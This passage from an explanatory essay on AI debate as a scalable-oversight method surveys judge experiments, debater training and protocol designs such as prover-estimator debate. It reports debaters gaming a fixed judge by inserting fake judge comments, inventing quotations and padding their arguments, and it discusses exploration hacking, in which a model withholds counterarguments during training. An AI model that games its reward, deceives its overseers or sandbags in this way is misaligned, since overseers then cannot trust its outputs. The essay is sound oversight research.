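| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The consultant named the right answer less often as it got better at choosing which cells to show the judge. Suppose the image is a 3. Most combinations of four cells make the judge favour 3, with at most 98% confidence, but one unusual combination makes the judge 99% sure the image is an 8. A consultant that picks cells at random will name 3, while one that searches every combination will name 8 and show the misleading one. In a debate, Alice controls only two of the four cells, and Bob will use the other two to counter the false impression.

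Debate's results held roughly steady as the players improved, but even at the playing strength where it did best, it beat random cells by less than three points on every kind of image. The opponent seems to have kept Alice away from misleading combinations without helping her find the truth.

The experimenters then trained new judges on evidence that the players had selected. Each judge also saw which answer the player had named. After each round, the judge adjusted towards the true answer, and the players searched for their best moves against the adjusted judge. This is roughly like moving up the levels of reasoning until neither side gains by changing its strategy.

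| Images | Protocol | Judge trained on random cells | Judge trained on selected cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Consultancy | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Digits | Debate | 95.3% | 93.4% |
| Clothing, altered | Consultancy | 50.6% | 75.5% |
| Clothing, altered | Debate | 73.3% | 75.4% |

The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because players facing the trained judges searched only 1,296 possibilities per image. Still, debate's advantage disappeared with trained judges. On the altered clothing, training the judge improved consultancy by about 25 points and debate by about two. A judge's knowledge of how players choose evidence seems to partly substitute for an opponent who can add more evidence, much as Milgrom and Roberts argued about sophisticated decision makers and competing parties.

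Another test shuffled the cells so that the judge couldn't tell who had picked which. On digits, a judge that didn't know Alice's answer was right 92.3% of the time when the cells were labeled by who picked them and 87.0% when they weren't. With four alternating turns, it was right 85.2% of the time with labels and 73.7% without. The labels may have helped partly by letting the judge work out which digit Alice was defending. They made little difference once the judge could see her answer. That judge had learned to accept Alice's answer nearly every time, but it gave detectable lies low enough confidence that she usually did best by telling the truth.

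Evidence also stopped being useful when the players weren't competing. Under one rule, Bob also had to name an answer and could name the same one as Alice. He often did, which left neither player with anything to gain from showing useful cells. A judge that couldn't see their answers was right only about 58% of the time on digits, slightly worse than with random cells, although Alice's answer was right about 90% of the time.

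The trained judges learned from thousands of images with known answers, like the receivers in the disclosure games who saw the secret number after every round. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed because training it during the debates would assume the truth was already known, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

### Language models that check and language models that summarise

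Language models can judge debates in words, where the judge has to understand an argument as well as see the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on logic puzzles with coloured grids. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In debate, but not in consultancy, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution and giving reasons before the judge decided.

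The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done any checking of their own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
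|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments, says that debate helped when the judge was above "a capabilities threshold", and a later version extends this claim to maths. The paper describes the threshold more narrowly. A judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't predict whether debate will help it, as Gemini 3 Flash's 13% suggests. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's objection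 as something to check. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. The first gain in the table also shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt.

Judges below the threshold had problems beyond missing information. In one case, a critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input, *n*, was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special case for *n* = 0, which the program did not contain, and then rejected the objection with high confidence.

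A stronger judge worked through a similar objection. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, *s*. The proposed program rejected a total only if it was smaller than *n*, but the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge rederived this minimum and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program accepted this input even though the minimum for three nodes is 5, so the judge rejected the program. The same judge had approved it without the critic.

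Neither objection required the judge to consider why the critic had raised it, so the inference depth was zero, but gpt-oss-20B still failed. Further argument didn't help either. Among the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts.

Checking a claim can also mislead a judge that ignores which debater chose it. In another experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, debated questions about fictional countries. The judge hadn't read the descriptions of those countries but could ask another model whether they supported a statement. The dishonest debater fooled a small judge, Llama 3 8B, 18.6% of the time when the judge could ask no questions and 26.1% when it could ask two. In most of the new errors, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, confirmed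 it, and sided with that debater. A judge that considered the debaters' incentives would have expected a dishonest debater to include true statements. A larger judge also got worse with a few questions, but mostly because the model answering them rejected true statements by mistake.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

None of those language models had practised against its judge, as debaters do in training. An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when the debaters had trained this way. Kenton and colleagues asked whether debate would also stop a much more capable model from learning to fool its judge.

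They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the baseline, the judge voted on Alice's solution without criticism from Bob.

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her answers became less accurate. She began inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

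With Bob in the game, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers held roughly steady for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for matching the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between the baseline and training on the known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasted. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

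In early runs without a length limit, however, Bob's criticisms kept getting longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with debaters exploiting the judge unless designers restrict the players.

Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), Alice's solutions became more accurate, but Bob learned to win with false criticisms. Before training, the model was already close to its best at solving those problems and judging solutions, so Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues think that harder problems and more capable models made their own test more realistic. The results partly agree, since accuracy rose in both experiments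 and the unrestricted Bob in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also exploited the judge.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by allowing it fewer than 50 words and no private reasoning, Bob learned to bluff. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised her final accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no reply, although she also began writing in capitals and making accusations.

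The debaters' instructions had little effect on what they learned. In one version, Bob's instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because he scored higher when Alice lost. In another version, Alice's instructions were to give wrong answers, but she learned to ignore them because right answers won more votes.

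In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train Bob to label Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do it well. He improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent for him to learn much.

Models also seem to generalise better at exploiting the judge than at solving maths problems. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The difference was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, while each maths problem needs its own skills. A debater that finds one such weakness may be able to exploit it on almost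 any question.

### How many levels language models can follow

Training can produce these strategies without the debaters thinking about what the judge expects. Language models can also reason through the levels explicitly. In a 2024 replication of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, models trained to reason went around three levels deep, compared with fewer than two for people. Current models can go much deeper when they know how many levels to use.

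Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built new games in which each of the first ten levels of reasoning leads to a different move. In some older tests, a level-2 player makes the same move as a level-0 player, so the move doesn't identify the level. A model may also have read the solutions to well-known games.

One game is a version of the 11–20 game in which players request between 50 and 70. A player who asks for exactly two less than the opponent gets a bonus of 24, so level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and level 10 for 50. In a harder game, five players sit in a ring and the requests run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so a model can't find them by subtracting the same number each time.

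Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents from level 0 to level 9. They either described the opponent's level to the model or showed it 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. The table shows the range across the four models when that variation was smallest.

| Game | Correct moves when told the opponent's level | Correct moves when inferring it from past moves |
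|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 1–3% |

When told the level, all four models were usually within one step of the right answer, even at depths no person is known to use in such games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest because above level 4 it tended to stop one step short, though the steps it took were nearly always correct.

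Inferring the level from past moves was much harder. The models did better when they wrote down what the opponent might expect them to do, but that doesn't prove the writing caused the improvement. The experiment measures how far models can reason when a game requires it, so it doesn't show how far they would reason in a debate without prompting.

A debater that can follow ten levels of reasoning may still misjudge how suspicious a particular judge is. Training removes much of that difficulty, because the reward shows which arguments work on the judge. Kenton's Alice, for example, began impersonating the judge's level without first having to work it out.

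### Why the gap matters more than the level

A judge's accuracy depends on how well the judge's expectations match what the debaters are actually doing. In the hotel certificate example, Bob may leave out certificates at random, hide scores below 50, or hide scores below 25. The average hidden score is then 50, 25 or 12.5. Subtracting that average from each judge's estimate gives the judge's error:

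| Judge | Bob leaves certificates out at random | Bob hides scores below 50 | Bob hides scores below 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value (estimates 50) | 0 | 25 too high | 37.5 too high |
| Incentive-aware (estimates 25) | 25 too low | 0 | 12.5 too high |
| Anticipating (estimates 12.5) | 37.5 too low | 12.5 too low | 0 |

Each judge's approach is exactly right for one version of Bob. If Bob has no strategy, a judge who takes him at face value does perfectly well, and a judge who anticipates a strategy does worst. Knowing that a judge can reason through two levels, or that a debater can reason through ten, is therefore not enough to predict how well the judge will do.

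The level still has some effect. A judge who is one plan behind Bob overestimates the score by 25 points at the first step and by 12.5 at the next, so the same gap causes a smaller error here when both sides reason further. The error shrinks because a score can't fall below 0, which limits how much Bob can hide. An argument in words has no such limit, and a trained debater may find a weakness in the judge unrelated to levels, such as a preference for long answers.

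Since the debaters train against the judge, teaching the judge to follow one more level of strategic reasoning helps only until the debaters adapt. If one debater makes a misleading argument, the other can reduce the damage by exposing it. But the other debater is also adapting to the judge, and may find it easier to exploit the judge than to expose the argument.

Debate needs debaters who know things the judge doesn't. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics helped only when they were better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. This advantage becomes a problem when debaters use it strategically in ways the judge fails to allow for. In the remake of the pixel experiment, strengthening Bob led Alice to name the right answer slightly more often on most kinds of image, but it also made the revealed cells harder for the judge to interpret.

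### Where machine judges differ from people

These experiments let us watch a debater adapt to a judge, but the judges are poor stand-ins for people in several ways. The 2018 image judge had no information that the debaters were trying to win. Human judges know this from the start, though the disclosure experiments suggest that they don't make full use of it.

Kenton and colleagues used a judge and debaters from the same family of models, with similar training. The researchers warn that a person overseeing a much more capable system may make different kinds of mistakes. Their set-up may be more realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next. A fixed model is also unusually easy to target, because a debater can practise on it as often as training allows without the model adapting. People learn and differ from one another, unlike a fixed program trained to predict their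 verdicts.

Carro and colleagues found that the same kind of debate improved human judges' accuracy but had mixed effects on models. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The models started out knowing far more than the people, so they had less room to improve. When panels of similar models discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

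Levels aren't fully comparable between models and people either. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models often retrieve the solutions to famous games from their training data, whereas people have to work them out with limited memory and attention. In models trained to reason, depth is limited instead by how much computing and text they can use. This argument is theoretical, and Zhang and Sarkar's new games were designed to make retrieval harder. But a model and a person may stop at level 2 for different reasons, so the same briefing or training might not help both.

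People may also reason differently when they know they are facing an AI system. Teo cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people playing a guessing game chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. Human judges might likewise expect more planning from AI debaters. That would help if the debaters were planning that far ahead, but would make judges too suspicious if they weren't.

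## Debate rules that limit how deeply the judge must reason

If debaters adapt to whatever the judge has learned, teaching the judge one more level of reasoning may not help for long. Debate designers can instead do some of the reasoning in advance and build it into the rules, as in Go, where a novice only has to count the score to tell who won. Most proposed rules work only if the debaters are good at finding each other's mistakes.

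### Narrowing the dispute to one step

The prime-counting debate narrows a disagreement to a single number. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12 and 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
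| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10 and 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime and 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, notices that 9 is 3 × 3, and rules against Alice. The judge doesn't have to decide which of Alice's claims to examine, because Bob has done that. But the judge learns only that seven is wrong, not that the right answer is six.

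Cross-examination gets to the disputed step without the intermediate rounds. In their paper on the efficiency of debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse it using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Each gate takes in two bits and puts out one. An AND gate, for example, puts out 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit's final output is 0:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
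2. Bob either accepts her list or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If her own list ends in a 1, he can simply point to the final gate.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named.
4. The judge reads Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

Identifying one gate takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and step 4 takes three more, so the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. For a circuit of a million gates, that is 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds only one more.

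Under an alternative rule, the debaters start at the final gate and take turns pointing to one of the current gate's inputs until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge has to read every move, so how much they read depends on how many layers the circuit has. If the million gates form a thousand layers, the judge reads about a thousand bits instead of 23.

These figures count the bits a judge reads and don't measure how hard the final check is for a person. A judge can check an AND gate in a moment, but could spend an hour deciding whether a step in an ordinary argument follows. Such a step might be "the hotel has had three complaints since June, so it is probably dirty", which takes several hundred bits just to write down.

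Alice can also mislead the judge without making a false claim. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest debaters whose claims were all correct but together gave the wrong impression, which leaves Bob no single claim to dispute. They address this by adding a question to every round about which overall answer looks better, given everything said in that round. Bob can choose to argue about that question and explain what Alice left out. The judge then doesn't have to notice the omission unaided, but has to weigh a much broader question than whether one step is correct.

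### Treating unchallenged claims as conceded

In cross-examination, Alice's claim stands if Bob names no faulty gate. Designers can apply the same rule to a whole debate, so that any claim the opponent doesn't challenge counts as conceded. The judge then only has to see whether Bob objected, whereas in the one-pixel game the judge needed to believe five things about Bob before treating his silence as evidence.

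In free text, even that can be hard to see. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters list their claims separately and attach each objection to a particular claim. Under the rules, one claim and its objection went forward to the next round, and whoever won the final round won the debate. Careless judges could still spoil the result. The online workers the researchers first recruited gave poor verdicts, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly.

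Under the concession rule, the judge no longer has to reason about the five beliefs about Bob, but the designers have to make sure they are true. To test whether Bob is capable enough, they could plant errors in Alice's arguments and count how many he catches. If he catches 95%, he would miss only one in twenty of Alice's own errors, provided they are of the same kind. But if she trains against him, she may learn which errors he misses and make only those. The designers would then have to test him on errors chosen by a trained opponent.

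The concession rule also depends on Bob being willing to object. In its outline of a safety argument for debate, UK AISI considers "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids a successful strategy during training so that training won't reinforce it. Bob might, for example, withhold good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. The judge would then treat each omission as an admission that Alice was right.

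UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. One of its ideas for checking Alice is to hold her strategy fixed while training Bob further. The same test could also be used to check Bob, because if Alice's reward fell sharply, he must have had better objections available than the ones he had been using.

### Scoring each move separately

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes scoring each statement as soon as a debater makes it. If a statement seems to defeat the previous one, the debater who made it gains one point and the other loses two. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores nothing for that turn. The debate ends when nobody has anything to add, but it may also end at random after any turn.

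His example is a person deciding what to do with $100. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. This convinces the judge, so Bob gains one point and Alice loses two. Alice answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, so Alice gains one point and Bob loses two. Bob then concedes.

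Both debaters finish with −1, even though Alice's suggestion survived. If Bob had conceded immediately, both would have scored 0. The scoring therefore discourages objections that the other side can answer.

Under one debate rule, the judge decides only whether each statement would defeat the previous one if nobody replied. The judge can therefore take each statement at face value, without considering what the debaters are saving for later. The debaters also have less reason to plan far ahead, because each score depends on only one reply.

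The penalty is larger than the gain in order to deter a debater who has lost the argument from replying with a lie. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and *r* is the chance that the opponent exposes the lie if there is time. With a penalty of *L* points, the lie earns 1 − 0.9 × r × L on average:

| Chance that the opponent exposes the lie, given time | Average score, penalty of 1 | Average score, penalty of 2 |
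|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 75% | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

With a penalty of one point, a debater gains by lying even against an opponent who would always expose the lie, because the debate might end before the opponent can do so. With a penalty of two, the debater gains only if the opponent would expose the lie less than about 56% of the time.

The larger penalty can also deter honest objections. Shah pointed out that if Alice opened with a lie, Bob might say nothing, because he would gain one point for an honest objection but then lose two if she found a convincing reply. If we ignore the chance that the debate ends early, Bob should object only if he thinks the probability that she will succeed is below 50%. Demski agreed that this was "really bad" and called the 50% requirement "a pretty high bar".

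He later added a note to the essay admitting that he had given little argument for preferring this scoring. He had wanted to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but no scoring rule solves the worst case he and Shah had discussed, in which every argument has a convincing rebuttal.

The game is also no longer zero-sum, so both debaters may do better by not pointing out each other's flaws. Demski quotes a warning about this from Vojtěch Kovařík, a co-author of the paper on feature debate. Even honest debaters would pose a training problem, because they would concede so early that they got little practice at answering lies. But neither debater ever has to defend a false answer, so if developers could detect deception inside a model, they could penalise it without making the game unplayable.

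The scoring rule also matters when debaters state probabilities. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. Suppose Bob says 98% and Alice says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating.

One recommendation is to use a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes heavily, such as giving each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Under this rule, Alice, who is overconfident, beats Bob by 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses by 5.3 when it is false, so she loses by about 0.09 on average. The judge has to find out whether the claim was true but doesn't have to notice that Alice is overconfident.

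### Making debaters commit early

In the experiments with handwritten digits, the honest side won much more often when the liar had to name a digit first. A debater arguing in words can also avoid committing to a claim by changing what the words mean.

Suppose Alice says there are nine primes from 1 to 22, when there are only eight. She claims that five lie "between 1 and 11" and four "between 11 and 22". If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. If he disputes the second, she lists 11, 13, 17 and 19. Each list fits her wording, so a judge who sees only the disputed half will find nothing wrong. To catch Alice, the judge would have to suspect that she was counting 11 twice.

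Barnes and Christiano's solution is to save a copy of Alice when she makes the statement. Bob can later question the copy, which doesn't know which half the debate moved to. He might ask one copy whether the first range includes 11 and another whether the second does. If both say yes, he can quote the contradiction. If only one says yes, Alice has committed to a definition and one of her counts is wrong. The judge only has to compare two short quotations.

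*Writeup* introduced this rule as "cross-examination", in which the opponent asks questions instead of naming a faulty step. It works only if Bob notices the ambiguity. It is also hard to use with human debaters, because nobody can save a copy of them. Barnes and Christiano suggested instead calling in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, or letting debaters go back and change an answer.

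Early commitment can hurt an honest debater who planned badly. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, a physics problem about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost on one step unless it could go back and reorganise that part of its argument.

### Choosing the speaking order

The last speaker can make a claim that the opponent gets no chance to answer. A careful judge should discount it, but how much depends on what the opponent would have said. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal model, changing who starts alters the number of bits the judge must read by at most one, because the honest side can always win, which isn't guaranteed when judges are fallible.

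Designers can choose the last speaker at random. Whoever speaks last in a given debate still has an advantage, but it doesn't always go to the same side. Suppose the debater with the true answer wins 70% of the time when speaking last and 40% when speaking first. If that debater always spoke first, training would favour the false answer. With a random order, the true answer wins 55% of the time, so training favours it.

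A person relying on a single verdict still has to account for the order in which the debaters spoke. In Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about cities, the same two facts led to different verdicts depending on who spoke first.

Demski's random stopping handles the last word differently, by keeping debaters from knowing which turn will be final. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, every speaker faces a 90% chance of a reply. Christiano advised judges to trust an unchallenged claim less when fewer moves remained, but under random stopping the expected number of remaining moves is always the same. The final statement still goes unanswered, and nearly one debate in five ends within two turns, perhaps before a debater can raise an important objection.

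The rules must also settle who chooses the topic of the next round. When Barnes and Christiano let a randomly picked debater choose, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from reaching anything the judge could decide. They therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing. If neither debater accepts the deduction, the debate ends.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

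Most of these rules fail if Bob knows that Alice's argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. While testing structured debates on physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often create this situation. They call an argument obfuscated if it contains an error that neither debater can feasibly locate.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Bob can run a quick test that proves it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice insists that it is prime. She picks a dividing point and claims that the number has no prime factor below it and none above it. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't reliably tell which, because that would let him find a factor. If he challenges a true claim, Alice can defend it and win.

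A judge might realise that Bob couldn't be expected to find a factor and so decide not to hold his failure against him. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater could persuade a judge of this in such a clear case. But the judge is then reasoning about what Bob could have found, which the concession rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Alice can build similar arguments on other subjects. To defend a false claim, F, she looks for a statement, A, that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. When A is false, the second claim counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met.

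She can split each of these claims again in a similar way. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims. One is false, and every claim is equally likely to be the false one. If Bob picks a claim at random, he has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could construct arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. The judge can't reject every long, fragile argument, because honest ones may look the same. Their examples of honest arguments had around 30 claims with less than half of the reasoning written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

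Few people can tell a claim that is 99% likely from one that is 96% likely, but the difference compounds over a long argument. If an argument needs 30 independent claims to be true, it has a 74% chance of being right when each claim is 99% likely, but only a 29% chance when each is 96% likely.

Irving and colleagues' PSPACE argument avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any flaw. Real debaters could write out every step of the argument for the opponent to check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own version is short.

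Barnes and Christiano used human debaters. UK AISI lists it as an open question whether AI debaters will produce obfuscated arguments as the theory predicts.

### Letting the opponent express doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address this problem by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false claim and only says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that Bob, the estimator, is wrong about one of them. The debate runs as follows:

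1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among those claims.
4. A random draw, using Bob's probabilities, labels each claim true or false. A rule agreed in advance works out which answer to the larger question follows from these labels. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
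5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for that claim.
6. When the debate reaches a claim simple enough for a person, the judge decides whether it is true, and the rules compare Bob's probability with that verdict.

Suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with 100 claims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. One is false, but nobody knows which. Under the older rules, Bob has a 1% chance of picking the false claim. Under these rules, he can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is 99% likely to be true.

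If Alice picks a claim and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99, which is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something about the claims that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

If neither debater can find a flaw in Alice's argument, it stands under the concession rule, but she loses in prover-estimator debate. The judge in prover-estimator debate doesn't have to consider whether Bob should have found the flaw, and sees only one small claim at the end.

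A dishonest Bob can use the same strategy against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 claims are true, but Bob says exactly one is false. Alice knows he is wrong, but his probability for any single claim is off by only one percentage point, so she gains very little by exposing him. The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't depend on every claim being exactly right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, the chance that its conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε when each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A small ρ means a robust argument. If 100 claims must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

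Their example of a robust argument is a set of drug studies. Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that the drug works, and the question is whether most of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to claim that about 100 of the 400 are wrong, so he must give each one about a 25% chance of being wrong. If Alice knows that the studies are sound, she can pick any of them and show that he is off by about 25 percentage points. Here, ρ is 4.

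The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ in every round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds before the judge's decision, the rounds have weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the decision has a weight of 1. An honest Alice can therefore make up for early losses when the judge's decision exposes Bob.

A single debate's reward is only loosely related to the truth, so this last verdict isn't enough to answer the original question. Developers would look at Alice's average reward over many debates instead. Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where *d* is the number of rounds.

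The main drawback is that Alice can lose when she is right. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step fails, so it isn't stable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for such claims. UK AISI describes the protocol as safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones, because unstable questions get no answer.

The guarantee that Bob can compete with Alice also holds only on average over many questions. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to adapt to her during training. The proof's upper bound on Bob's effort rises more than eightfold with each extra claim in a round, which favours breaking a question into a few pieces at a time. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability.

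Prover-estimator debate also loses some protection against shifting definitions. UK AISI points out that a debater could change a word's meaning between claims. A judge who sees only the final claim would not notice the change, and Bob has no saved copies of Alice to question.

### Choosing a claim at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob has an even simpler job. Alice breaks her answer into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those claims. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that claim. At the end, a person judges one small claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

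Suppose Alice says that most of the published papers on some statistical method support it. If she claims that 50 papers out of 99 do, a single mistake would reverse her conclusion, so Bob can reject the argument without reading any of them. If she claims that two-thirds do, he picks one of those at random to read. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those papers don't support the method, so he has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that doesn't.

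Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is, or even whether there is one, so the judge only has to believe that he followed the procedure, not that he is clever. Honesty is guaranteed to be each debater's best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other debater does.

One debate proves little, because a false answer may lose only one debate in ρᵈ when there are *d* levels of claims. Developers therefore have to repeat the debate many times. The table gives the number of human judgements needed for a 95% chance of catching a false answer, assuming that ρ is 4 and that each claim splits into 99 smaller ones.

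| Levels of claims | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Judgements needed | Theoretical minimum for any method | Claims at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 4 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 15 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 58 | 970,299 |

Three levels require 191 human judgements, far fewer than the 970,299 needed to check everything but many more than the single check needed in cross-examination. Cross-examination saves the judge's time by making Alice write out the entire argument, which may be impossible.

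Li and colleagues proved a theoretical minimum by showing that no protocol can do much better if it uses people only to answer questions. This minimum applies when every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. To beat it, designers would need to know something about how people reach their judgements.

### When human answers are inconsistent

Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the human judges each small claim correctly. If the debate is repeated many times, even rare judging mistakes can make the method unreliable. Suppose judges wrongly reject 1% of true claims, and developers reject any answer that loses even one of its 191 debates. An honest Alice would then have an 85% chance of losing at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁹¹).

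Developers could instead compare how often Alice loses. If judges make mistakes 1% of the time in either direction, an honest Alice would lose about 1% of her debates, while a dishonest one could lose as few as 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 95% reliability would take around 750 debates.

Other theoretical work models the judge as inconsistent. In the protocol that Holland and colleagues study, the same question can get a different answer each time someone asks it. If Bob disputes a probability that Alice reports, the protocol collects many independent human answers to that question and compares their average with her figure.

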